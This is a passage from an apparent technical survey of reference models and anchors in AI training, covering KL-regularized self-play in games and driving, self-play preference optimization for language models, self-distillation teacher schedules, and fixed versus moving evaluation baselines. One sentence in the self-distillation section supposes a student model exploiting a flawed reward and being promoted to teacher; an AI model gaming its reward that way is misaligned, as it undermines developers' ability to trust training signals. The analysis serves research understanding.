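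This follows from the formula for πₖ. At an equilibrium, every action a player uses earns the same, so the exponential multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and keeps the ratios between them that the reference had. The policy's starting weights mattered much less. When Leal started the policy at a 5% bluffing rate and the reference at 30%, the policy ended at 30%, and with the rates swapped it ended at 5%. The starting weights seemed to matter more in Roe and colleagues' DPO loops, where each round stopped long before reaching its optimum.

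A frozen reference caused no bias when it was an equilibrium. When it was a mixture of an equilibrium and random play, exploitability stayed between 0.08 and 0.25, which is large for a game in which the first player loses only 0.056 on average. Weakening the penalty reduced exploitability to 0.085, but weakening it further made training unstable. When the reference started at an equilibrium and then moved, the median exploitability across five small games was 0.00005.

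The study covers only tiny games, in which Leal could compute every payoff exactly, and steering sometimes failed even there. In one game, a reference set at 0.32 led to the wrong equilibrium, at about 0.186. Exploitability was almost zero and didn't expose the error, since it detects drift away from the set of equilibria but not within it. In another game, too large a learning step scattered the runs among different near-equilibria, so a single run could land on the intended one by luck.

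That hidden drift is harmless against a perfect opponent, but it changes the results against imperfect ones and matters most when players have to cooperate.

### Human conventions in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. All players give their orders simultaneously, and a unit can support another player's attack or defense, so players need each other's help even though only one can win outright. In the no-press version, they can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves. This requires shared conventions, and the ones people use aren't in the rules.

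DORA, an agent that learned by self-play without human data, illustrates the difference. It became superhuman in a two-player zero-sum version of Diplomacy, but it plays the seven-player game poorly with anyone except copies of itself. More training can't fix this because the game doesn't contain the information DORA is missing.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, trained a network to imitate human games and used it as a frozen reference. On each turn, their agent searched for good moves with a penalty λ·KL(π‖τ) for moving away from the imitation policy τ. After enough search, the policy has the same form as the exact solution in the first section, τ·exp(Q/λ), where Q is the average value of a move against the other players' predicted moves.

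Imitation alone predicted human orders well but played weakly, while unpenalized search played well but predicted human orders poorly. With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of it. With λ = 0.001, the agent beat unpenalized search by about 5% on score and 6% on prediction. The anchor therefore improved both play and prediction of human orders, at least against opponents that imitated people.

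Search around an imitation policy also improved predictions of human moves in chess and Go, where optimal play doesn't depend on conventions. For chess players rated 1900 to 1999, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. A program doesn't need an anchor to win these games, but people may want one so that they can understand and learn from its moves. Jacob and colleagues also proved that in two-player zero-sum games, the bias from the anchor is at most proportional to λ.

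### Anchored agents in a tournament with people

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) kept the same kind of human anchor frozen throughout self-play training. Its agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as a mixture of types. In each simulated decision, every player draws a value of λ. A player with a large λ plays much as a typical human would, while one with a small λ plays mainly to win. Diplodocus itself then plays with a small λ, so it expects human-like behavior from the others but doesn't have to stay close to that behavior itself.

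They compared two versions of Diplodocus against other agents that used human data differently. BRBot learned to do as well as possible against six players who followed the imitation policy, so the frozen human model was its opponent, not its anchor. DNVI started from networks trained on human games, then trained by self-play with no anchor. The table shows each agent's average score, where an equal share among the seven players is 14.3%. The Elo rating adjusts for the strength of opponents and the starting position.

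| Agent | Use of human data | Score among other agents | Score among people | Elo rank among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Frozen anchor | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Frozen anchor | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Frozen opponents | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | – | – |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The scores against people come from a tournament of 200 games, 50 for each of the four agents. Every game had one agent and six people, drawn from 62 participants who ranged from beginners to experts. They knew one player was an AI but not which one. The organizers paid them by the hour, not by results, to discourage collusion. Players had five minutes per turn, and each game ended at a random time so that nobody could plan for the last turn. The ranking covers the 43 players, including the agents, who played at least five games.

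The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or even BRBot. The contractor that ran the games also ended many of the first 80 or so too early. But three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

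We learn most about the reference from DNVI's score among other agents, because DNVI began with human conventions and lost them. When Bakhtin and colleagues tested all the agents with the same search method, DNVI and DORA got worse at predicting human moves as training went on, while Diplodocus-High stayed accurate and became much stronger. They also trained a variant that started from human play but didn't use its retrained move-proposing network in the self-play games. This limited the drift, and the variant scored 20%.

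None of these experiments tested a reference that started as the human policy and then moved. The Kuhn poker results suggest that such a reference would keep some human conventions, those that don't lower the payoff of a player who follows them. But the Kuhn poker references that kept their influence under resets were already equilibria, whereas human play in Diplomacy contains many mistakes. Resets would remove both mistakes and conventions whenever they appeared to lower the policy's payoff against copies of itself. A convention that helps only because other people follow it could therefore disappear, and the self-play score would not reflect the loss.

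### A small human anchor for driving

Driving has the same problem, because a reward for reaching a destination safely doesn't specify which side of the road to use, and a population of self-play drivers could agree on either. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked how much human data an anchor needs to prevent this. They trained small imitation policies on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of recorded driving, froze them, and used each one as the reference for training a new policy in simulation. The new policy earned 1 for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. It trained for the equivalent of about 63 years.

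The penalty was KL(τ‖π), which reverses the usual order in RLHF by putting the human model τ first. It is largest when the policy almost never does something that people often do.

To test the policies, Cornelisse and colleagues let each one control a single car in 10,000 new scenarios while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. The success rate is the share of trips in which the car reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road. A collision counts as at-fault if the controlled car caused it.

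| Human data in the anchor | Success | Collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no anchor) | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 97.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 97.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Anchoring self-play to an imitation policy trained on 30 minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. An imitation model trained on the full 52 days of data had an at-fault rate of 1.6%, so the anchored policy had a lower rate with about 2,500 times less data. But the overall success rate hardly changed, because the anchored policy left the road more than twice as often. With only 10 minutes of data, it did worse overall than with no anchor. A frozen anchor can pass on its own errors along with human habits, and an imitation policy trained on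 little data probably makes more errors.

The recorded road users also can't react, whereas a real person might brake or make room for a car that behaves oddly. The test therefore measures how well a policy fits around recorded human behavior, not how well it cooperates with people.

### SPIN and the α-SPIN anchor

For language models, the preferred behavior can come from a dataset, a judge or the reference model. SPIN (see the first section) uses human-written answers from a dataset as the preferred ones and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. The process should stop when the two are indistinguishable. The reference moves freely, but the target stays fixed because the human answers don't change, much as it does in Stratego.

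The formula for DPO's optimum in the section on iterated preference optimization shows what an exact round would do. If p is the distribution of human answers, training gives

πₜ₊₁ ∝ πₜ · (p/πₜ)^(1/β)

With β = 1, the policy would match the human answers after one round. With β = 0.1, it would overshoot and end up nine times as far from them, in log-probability, as it started. Real training stops much earlier, but overshooting could contribute to the instability that Alami and colleagues set out to fix.

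Their method, α-SPIN, replaces the reference with the geometric mixture of last round's model and the base model (see the first section). If the process settles, its final log-probabilities are a weighted average of those of the base model and the human answers, and the base model's share is

(1 − α) / (1 − α + 1/β)

With α = 0.95 and β = 0.1, the base model's share is only 0.5%, so the anchor hardly shifts the target. Alami and colleagues reported results only for α = 0.95, because values below 0.8 kept Gemma-2B so close to the base model that it barely improved. The formula doesn't predict this, since even α = 0.5 gives the base model a share of less than 5%. Their runs must have stopped far short of the end point, and at that stage an anchor mainly slows progress.

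On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, α-SPIN seemed to do better than SPIN on humanities and science questions, but the only evidence is a chart of scores by subject. There is more detailed evidence about the opponents, the models that supply the rejected answers. After three rounds, α-SPIN averaged 47.6 on six standard benchmarks when the rejected answers came from the last two models, and 46.7 when they came from the last model alone. More than half of that small gap came from school mathematics.

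### Judges as the rules of the game

In other methods, two policies compete to write the answer that a preference model prefers. Each policy's payoff is its probability of winning, and at a Nash equilibrium, no other policy can beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time. This works even if the preferences are circular and no single reward could describe them. The preference model determines the winner, as the rules do in a game, so the target is only as good as that model.

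SPPO (self-play policy optimization) plays this game with a moving reference and no anchor. If P(y ≻ πₜ) is the probability that response y beats a response from the current policy, an ideal round gives

πₜ₊₁ ∝ πₜ · exp( P(y ≻ πₜ)/β )

A policy beats itself half the time, so its average payoff is ½ at the start of every round, whether its answers are improving or getting worse.

Nash-MD, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds an anchor to the base model π₀. It uses the same geometric mixture as α-SPIN, both as the reference and as the opponent. With small enough steps, it settles where

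π ∝ π₀ · exp( P(y ≻ π) / (β·(1 − α)) )

This is the equilibrium of a penalized game, as in round 1 of matching pennies. DeepNash then removes the bias toward the reference, but Nash-MD keeps it on purpose. That makes sense if the preference model is reliable only for responses resembling the base model's.

Nash-MD is also hard to implement because it mixes two models' probabilities for whole responses, while language models write one token at a time. Mixing the probabilities token by token gives a different result. Alami and colleagues trained a separate model to sample from the whole-response mixture, but performance fell from the second round onward.

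*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) samples from the current policy, as SPPO does, rather than from the mixture, and adds a separate penalty to the loss for moving away from the frozen base model. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral-7B, which scored 17.1% before training. PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, was the judge during training.

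| Round | Iterative DPO | SPPO, no anchor | RSPO, frozen anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.8% | 24.8% | 23.2% |
| 2 | 24.2% | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 3 | 22.3% | 28.5% | 35.4% |

The anchor slowed improvement slightly in the first round but helped a lot by the third. Training SPPO for longer didn't close the gap. When Tang and colleagues ran it themselves for nine rounds, its win rate peaked at 29.2% in the third and then declined. The anchor also raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 38.8% to 43.7%, but Gemma-2B's rose only from 50.5% to 51.8%. Tang and colleagues chose the type and strength of the penalty for each model but ran SPPO with its default settings, which probably exaggerates the difference.

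They attribute the improvement to the base model's ability to compensate for PairRM's errors. As evidence, the anchored Llama model trained with PairRM did about as well as an unanchored one trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge. If a better judge and an anchor can partly replace each other, the anchor probably supplies something the weak judge lacks.

The anchor also kept the answers varied. Tang and colleagues measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt overlapped. Over three rounds, the overlap rose from 0.751 to 0.758 with SPPO and fell from 0.747 to 0.691 with the usual KL penalty. If a preference model rates several answers equally, a policy trained by self-play without an anchor can settle on one of them and still be at an equilibrium. The penalty discourages the policy from dropping the others because the base model still gives them some probability.

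## Self-distillation from a frozen, averaged or refreshed teacher

In on-policy self-distillation, the reference model gives the policy a target to learn from, whereas in self-play and RLHF it mostly limits how far the policy can move. The policy (the student) writes an answer to a prompt. A copy of the model (the teacher) is then given that answer along with information the student never saw, such as an error message or a worked solution. Without generating any text, the teacher computes a probability for every possible next token at each point in the answer, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Because the teacher starts with the same weights as the student, its whole advantage comes from the extra information.

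In an example from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the function it wrote included n in the result. They then added the feedback "Don't include n" and recomputed the model's probabilities for the same code. The probabilities fell mainly for the few tokens that set the end of the range. GRPO would have given every token in the answer the same score.

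Writing y<t for the tokens before position t and c for the extra information, the loss is

loss = Σ KL( π(·|x, y<t) ‖ ρ(·|x, c, y<t) )

The sum runs over the positions in the answer, and no gradient flows into the teacher ρ. Some versions use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. Here the KL is the whole objective, not just a penalty, so the teacher determines the direction of training as well as how far the student moves. Developers can freeze the teacher, refresh it at intervals (a reset), average it, or use the student's current weights at every step.

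### Two methods from January 2026

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning), in which the extra information is an expert's demonstration. On a test of calling software tools, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems alone and 100% when given a demonstration for each. The model with demonstrations was 0.68 nats from the base model, compared with 1.26 nats for a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations.

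Shenfeld and colleagues compared three teachers and found that an averaged one worked best. Training with the frozen base model was stable but gave weaker results, which they attribute to the base model not reflecting what the student had learned. When the current student was the teacher, small random changes in token probabilities fed back into the teacher and grew until training diverged.

Hübotter and colleagues' method, SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), gives the teacher feedback on the student's own attempts. This feedback can be error messages and failed tests, or a correct answer from another of the student's attempts at the same problem. They tested four teachers on LiveCodeBench programming problems, with three seeds each. The averaged teacher moved 1% of the way toward the student at every step. The trust-region teacher was the geometric mixture from the first section,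 with a weight of 99% on the initial teacher and 1% on the current one, which limited how far its predictions could move from the initial teacher's.

| Teacher | Best accuracy in 90 steps | Average accuracy over 90 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Current student | 36.1 ± 1.6 | 29.8 ± 1.3 |
| Frozen | 48.8 ± 0.7 | 44.4 ± 0.2 |
| Averaged | 49.3 ± 0.3 | 45.3 ± 0.2 |
| Trust region | 50.6 ± 0.9 | 45.6 ± 0.2 |

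The results are better evidence for staying near the initial teacher than for moving away from it, though Hübotter and colleagues conclude that a teacher should improve along with the student. The two leading teachers beat the frozen one by only a small margin (the ranges are standard errors), and they hardly moved. After 90 steps at 1%, the starting model still makes up about 40% of the averaged weights. The trust-region teacher moves even less. If the current teacher gives a token 100 times the probability that the initial one did, the mixture raises that probability by only about 5% before rescaling.

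An SDPO teacher can still change after its weights are frozen, because the correct answers in its prompt come from the student and can change as the student learns. This may help explain how the frozen teacher's student reached 48.8%, even though the initial teacher solved only about 42.5% of the problems when it wrote answers itself. SDFT's demonstrations never change, which may be one reason freezing the teacher hurt performance more in SDFT.

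### How a moving teacher can amplify confidence

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (March 2026) reported the opposite ranking. They used SDPO to train models on about 14,000 mathematics problems and tested them on other problems, mostly from competitions. A teacher that moved 5% of the way toward the student at each step shortened answers faster and lowered scores more than a frozen one did. Even the frozen teacher, given full solutions as its extra information, reduced the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023, two sets of competition problems. GRPO raised both scores slightly.

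Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to the teacher's input. They took 100 problems that the model usually got wrong and had it answer them with different amounts of help. They then counted how often its answers used ten words that signal doubt, such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe".

| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
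| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| The model's own answer, written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A teacher with the full solution in its prompt seldom needs to reconsider. The student learns the same confident style but has no solution to rely on during a test. The teacher's corrections concentrate on expressions of doubt, and at "Hmm" the KL divergence between student and teacher was up to 6.8 times the average.

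Training on correct answers does not prevent the damage. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers that it had written with the solution in view, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 54.8 to 20.2. Fine-tuning on 800 correct answers written without help gave a score of 51.0. They also ran GRPO with a penalty on the doubt words. Scores fell again, though less than with SDPO, so the loss of these words seems to be a cause of the decline. Shenfeld and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem, in which student models sometimes opened an answer with "Based on the text..." when the prompt contained no text.

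Kim and colleagues describe the effect of a moving teacher as a feedback loop, in which a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher. A simple model shows how this could build up. Let s(y) be the amount by which the extra information raises the log-probability of an answer y. A student that exactly matches a frozen teacher gains s once. If the teacher then refreshes and the information has the same effect again, the student gains another s, so after k rounds

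πₖ ∝ π₀ · exp(k·s)

This is the formula for repeated resets, with s in place of r/β. Shenfeld and colleagues show that SDFT is equivalent to reinforcement learning with s as the reward. The useful part of s accumulates, but so does the part that only makes the student sound sure, while a frozen teacher limits the student to adding each part once. Actual growth should be slower than the formula predicts, because a hint has less effect on a model that has already learned its content.

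### Teacher schedules over 100 and 300 steps

In *When Should the Teacher Move?* (June 2026), Guo, Bi and colleagues varied only the teacher's update schedule. They trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO-style feedback on 1,890 multiple-choice chemistry questions and tested it on 210 others. The table shows accuracy for some of their schedules. The gates in the last row are explained below.

| Teacher | After 100 steps | Best in 300 steps | After 300 steps |
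|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh every 2 steps | 0.225 | – | – |
| Refresh every 3 steps | 0.673 | – | – |
| Refresh every 20 steps | 0.629 | – | – |
| Refresh every 50 steps | 0.755 | 0.744 | 0.000 |
| Averaged, 4% per step | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.713 |
| Frozen | 0.697 | 0.738 | 0.725 |
| Refresh when gates allow | – | 0.809 | 0.806 |

The 300-step scores come from separate runs, so the best one can be lower than the score after 100 steps. With a refresh at every step, answers grew so long that Guo and colleagues stopped the run at step 16.

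Guo and colleagues conclude that stable training depends on periods in which the teacher is completely frozen, not on how far it lags behind the student. Averaging at 4% keeps the teacher about 24 steps behind the student, the same average lag as a refresh every 50 steps, yet it scored lower. This evidence is weak. In a 100-step run, the 50-step schedule refreshes the teacher only once before the last step, so it is close to a frozen teacher. The ranking also reverses at a shorter lag, where averaging at 10% scored 0.645 and a refresh every 20 steps, which has the same lag, scored 0.629. The paper reports no repeats of the 100-step runs, and a lead of 0.755 over 0.713 amounts to about nine test questions.

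The longer runs are more convincing. When the teacher was refreshed every 50 steps, accuracy peaked at 0.744 at step 187, dropped to zero at step 189 and never recovered. Guo and colleagues attribute the collapse to the refresh at step 150, which copied the student into the teacher when the student's entropy was unusually high. A control run supports this explanation: when they kept the teacher from step 100 and skipped every later refresh, the student finished at 0.765 without collapsing.

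The 50-step schedule collapsed with all three seeds on both chemistry (between steps 189 and 230) and biology (between steps 120 and 170). Neither the averaged teacher nor the gated one collapsed in any of these runs. In one run each on physics and tool use, the 50-step schedule declined from its best score but didn't collapse. Guo and colleagues ran the frozen teacher for 300 steps only once, on chemistry.

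### Low KL during a collapse

When the teacher was refreshed every two steps, the student drifted from the original model, but the KL between student and teacher averaged only 0.031 over the run. The teacher's weights were never more than a step behind the student's, so the KL did not measure how far both had moved from the original model. Between steps 87 and 88, the student's average answer grew from about 2,555 tokens to 6,690, and it then stayed near the limit of 8,192. Entropy ended at 5.2, compared with 0.4 for the 50-step schedule.

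The failed run's average KL was low in absolute terms, but higher than the 0.008 with the frozen teacher and the 0.005 with a refresh every 50 steps, both of which did much better. A refresh every three steps averaged 0.085 and scored 0.673, so no cutoff on the average KL would have singled out the failed run. The average also covers the 87 steps before the answers exploded, so the KL may have been higher at the end.

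When the teacher has the student's current weights, a low KL is weak evidence that the student is good, because the KL measures only how much the extra information changes the model's predictions. It is zero for a perfect student that doesn't need that information, and also for a broken one that rambles in the same way whatever is in its prompt.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation*, trained agents on tasks with many tool calls, using the current model as its own teacher. When self-distillation failed, KL rose sharply and the reward fluctuated without clearly improving. Their chart also plots this KL for GRPO, which has no teacher, so it is probably the distance from a fixed model. If so, their result doesn't conflict with the low KL that Guo and colleagues measured from a moving teacher.

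Answer length was an earlier warning sign in Guo and colleagues' failed run, where the longest answers began to diverge from the average length about 12 steps before the jump.

### Refreshing only after the student improves

Guo and colleagues used that warning in their own method, which checks every five steps whether to refresh the teacher. It copies the student only if three conditions hold:

1. At least 30 steps have passed since the last refresh.
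2. The average reward over the last five steps is more than 0.05 above its level at the last refresh.
3. The longest answer in the last five steps is less than 3.2 times the average length.

They chose these numbers from the 100-step chemistry runs and used them unchanged on every task.

In the main chemistry run, the teacher was refreshed at steps 45, 85 and 130. The reward at the last refresh was 0.844, and the student never exceeded the 0.894 needed for another. The teacher therefore stayed frozen for the last 170 steps, during which test accuracy rose from 0.752 to 0.806. Refreshes must eventually stop in every run, because the reward can't exceed 1 and each refresh raises the reward needed for the next by at least 0.05. This allows fewer than 20 refreshes. By the formula above, it also limits how often the extra information can compound, whereas refreshing on a fixed schedule has no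 such limit.

Removing the conditions one at a time showed that the reward condition mattered most. Without it, the run collapsed at step 218. Without the 30-step wait, the teacher refreshed 12 times and accuracy ended at 0.731. Without the length condition, accuracy ended at 0.771. These are single runs, but the full method averaged 0.805 on chemistry over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.007.

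Freezing the teacher from step 100 is simpler and achieved about half of the gated teacher's lead over the original frozen teacher, scoring 0.765. The gates prevented collapse, but accuracy still fell from a best of 0.643 to 0.536 on tool use and from 0.573 to 0.485 on biology. Guo and colleagues ran no frozen teacher on those tasks, so it is unknown whether accuracy would have fallen less with one. These tasks also had answer keys. If the reward were flawed, a student that learned to exploit it would pass the reward condition and become the next teacher.

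### Why the studies disagree

Shenfeld, Hübotter and Guo and their colleagues found that the current student makes a bad teacher. They disagree about whether an averaged teacher is better than a frozen one, and the length of training partly explains why. In Guo and colleagues' chemistry runs, the averaged teacher led by 0.713 to 0.697 after 100 steps but trailed by 0.713 to 0.725 after 300. Both gaps are small, and the choice of checkpoint matters more. At its best checkpoint in 300 steps, the averaged teacher led by 0.798 to 0.738. Shenfeld and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best validation score, and Hübotter and colleagues counted results only up to step 90, so neither comparison would have shown a later decline.

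Update speed probably explains why Hübotter and colleagues found so little difference between their averaged and frozen teachers. It can't explain why Guo and colleagues' averaged teacher was ahead of the frozen one after 100 steps while Kim and colleagues' was behind in a run of similar length, because the two moved at almost the same speed, 4% and 5% per step. (The runs are less alike than they look, since each of Kim and colleagues' steps used 32 times as many answers.)

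That leaves the task and the extra information. Kim and colleagues note that the chemistry dataset has only six main types of problem, and that the LiveCodeBench experiments trained and tested on the same 131 problems, holding back some of the program tests. A model can solve familiar problems with a confident routine, but new ones more often require it to notice a mistake and change course. When they trained on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, SDPO quickly raised the training score with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO. SDPO hurt performance on unfamiliar competition problems in every case, and hurt it most when trained on the fewest problems.

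The teacher was frozen in those experiments, so the results explain where self-distillation helps or harms, but not directly why a moving teacher made the harm worse. The formula for repeated rounds suggests a link. Further rounds should help if the extra information mainly conveys knowledge the student lacks, and hurt if it mainly removes doubt. Testing this would require varying both the teacher's movement and its information on one task, which none of these studies did.

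Developers still use both averaged and frozen teachers. *PE-OPSD* (Lin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains image generators with an averaged teacher that gets a more detailed version of the user's prompt. *Fewer Tokens, More Self-Teaching* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the teacher frozen. The student gets only 5% of the tokens that represent an image, while the teacher gets all of them. Training raised the student's scores from 68.6% to 82.3% of the full model's. A frozen teacher suits this task because the student only has to match what the original model can already do with the whole image.

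## Measuring progress against fixed and moving baselines

A student can stay close to a moving teacher while both get worse, and a win rate against a moving opponent has the same weakness. *Tracking the Red Queen* (Cliff and Miller, 1995) describes this problem in simulated evolution, using pursuers and evaders that evolve against each other. The pursuers' success rate stays flat if both sides improve at the same rate, if neither changes, or if both get worse, and it can rise just because the evaders have declined. Cliff and Miller's remedy was to save the best individuals of every generation and test the current ones against opponents from earlier generations.

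Beating a system's past versions is weaker evidence of progress than beating opponents it has never faced. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress (against current opponents), historical progress (against past ones) and global progress (against new ones). They report that earlier competitive evolution experiments had shown no long-term global progress, and that most had ended in cycles in which populations abandoned and rediscovered similar strategies. DeepNash did better by this standard, since it beat people and programs it had not faced in training.

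### A rating that climbs in a circle

A rating ladder adds up each model's results against its predecessor. The Elo system predicts that a player rated D points above an opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). If every new version of a model beats the last one 60% of the time, each step adds 400 · log₁₀(0.6/0.4), or about 70 points. After three steps, the newest version is 211 points above the original and should beat it 77% of the time, provided that a single number can describe a model's strength.

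Suppose instead that training only moves the model around a circle of four styles. Each style beats the one before it 60% of the time and the one opposite it 50% of the time, and the fourth step returns the model to its original style.

| Steps from the original | Rating gained | Predicted wins over the original | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 141 | 69% | 50% |
| 3 | 211 | 77% | 40% |
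| 4 | 282 | 84% | 50% |

A developer who compares each version only with the previous one sees four wins in a row, even though the model ends where it started. These comparisons can also mislead when some of the improvement lasts. If a quarter of each step's advantage, in log-odds, were lasting and the rest circular, the third version would only break even with the original.

The self-rewarding models of Yuan and colleagues show a mild version of this. With ties counted as half a win, the judge's scores were 49.8% for M1 against the supervised baseline, 71.9% for M2 against M1, and 67.6% for M3 against M2. Chaining these results predicts that M3 would score 84% against the supervised baseline, but it scored 76%. Some of the gap may be sampling error, since the test had only 256 prompts.

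### Win rates against a fixed baseline

Comparing every model with the same opponent avoids the ladder. AlpacaEval, the source of many win rates in earlier sections, uses 805 instructions and stored answers from one baseline model. A judge compares each new model's answers with the stored ones. The first baseline was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which scores 50% by definition. GPT-4's win rate against it was 95.3%.

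A fixed baseline can no longer separate strong models well once they beat it on almost every instruction. GPT-4 scored 95.3%, losing on about 38 instructions. An improvement that doubles a model's odds of winning raises a score of 50% to 67%, but raises 95.3% only to 97.6%.

In January 2024, AlpacaEval's developers switched the baseline to GPT-4 Turbo to make the test harder and more current. New scores were no longer directly comparable with older ones. Suppose a model beats the old baseline 80% of the time and the new baseline beats the old one 90% of the time. On a single scale of strength, the same model would score 31% against the new baseline. Even this conversion wouldn't work for AlpacaEval, because the developers also replaced the judge and began counting each verdict as a probability instead of a win or a loss.

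A win rate can also change when the model's weights and the baseline stay the same. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, GPT-4 Turbo's score against its own stored answers rose from 50% to 64% when the prompt asked for as much detail as possible, and fell to 23% when it asked for concise answers. AlpacaEval now uses a statistical model of the judge's preferences to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. This raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

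Arena-Hard has a similar design. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes its first version, which uses 500 difficult prompts selected from Chatbot Arena and a March 2023 version of GPT-4 as the baseline. The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders and picks one of five verdicts, from a clear win to a clear loss. The leaderboard lists the baseline at 50.0 with no margin of error because the baseline defines the scale, but if some of its stored answers happened to be unusually poor, every other model's score would be too high.

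A benchmark's name doesn't identify its baseline. Arena-Hard v2.0 uses OpenAI's o3-mini for its hard prompts, while two multilingual versions use Aya Expanse 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *JudgeArena* (2026), which describes software for rerunning such benchmarks, lists the baseline and judge for each and warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with the published leaderboards. For MT-Bench, for example, the software uses stored GPT-4 answers as the baseline, whereas the official default is GPT-3.5.

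### Judges with circular preferences

Converting between baselines requires the judge's preferences to be transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 models on AlpacaEval's instructions. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions for three models of clearly different strength, and on 8.5% for three similar ones. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23% in every case.

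Part of the cause was position bias, a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. But GPT-4 Turbo was sometimes inconsistent even on instructions where the order of the answers made no difference. Asking the judge to reason first reduced position bias but made circular preferences more common. Letting it declare ties increased both.

These inconsistencies mostly cancelled out over the whole benchmark. When the judge saw both orders, Xu and colleagues found no three models that beat one another in a cycle. But they found that the win rates did not fit a single scale exactly. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were even, so they should have beaten Claude 3 Opus equally often, but GPT-4o won 68% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo won 72%.

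Small departures can reorder a leaderboard when many models have similar scores. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. That figure probably overstates the problem, because models with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance. Comparing every pair of models and fitting one rating to all the results raised the rank correlation with people's votes from 95.0% to 96.4%.

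The circle of styles above is therefore an extreme case, at least for a strong judge and models that different companies trained separately. A policy trained repeatedly against its previous version, with a single judge, is more likely to find a circular preference, because training rewards whatever beats that opponent. Testing the policy against several old checkpoints would reveal the cycle.

### Why the best model makes a poor baseline

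In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used five judges to compare all pairs of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, a total of 866,250 comparisons. They then used each model in turn as the only baseline and checked how well the resulting ranking matched the ranking from all pairs.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model. The ranking it produced had a Kendall correlation of 0.957 with the full ranking, so about 5 of the 231 pairs of models were in the wrong order. The worst baseline was o3, the strongest model in the set, with a correlation of 0.818 and about 21 pairs in the wrong order. Very weak baselines also did badly.

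This happens for the same reason that AlpacaEval saturated. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts didn't help rank the others. On average, two models received different verdicts on only 45% of prompts when compared against o3, and on 61% when compared against o3-mini. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a small difference between two models, where one does better on 55% of the prompts that separate them, requires 617 prompts on which their verdicts differ. The benchmark would therefore need 1,372 prompts with o3 as the baseline, or 1,012 with o3-mini, rather than its current 750.

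The choice of baseline mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. Switching from the worst judge to the best raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking by 0.18, from 0.33 to 0.51. Switching from the worst baseline to the best raised it by between 0.18 and 0.31, depending on the judge. Even the better combinations of judge and baseline correlated only moderately with the human ranking.

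A good baseline has to be about as strong as the models under test, so a fixed baseline becomes unsuitable as models improve. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that developers must keep adjusting the baseline, but doing so makes scores harder to compare over time. Developers can update the baseline and keep scores comparable if they save the old models' answers and compare them with the new baseline as well, using the same judge for old and new models. This links the two scales by measurement, without assuming that preferences are transitive.

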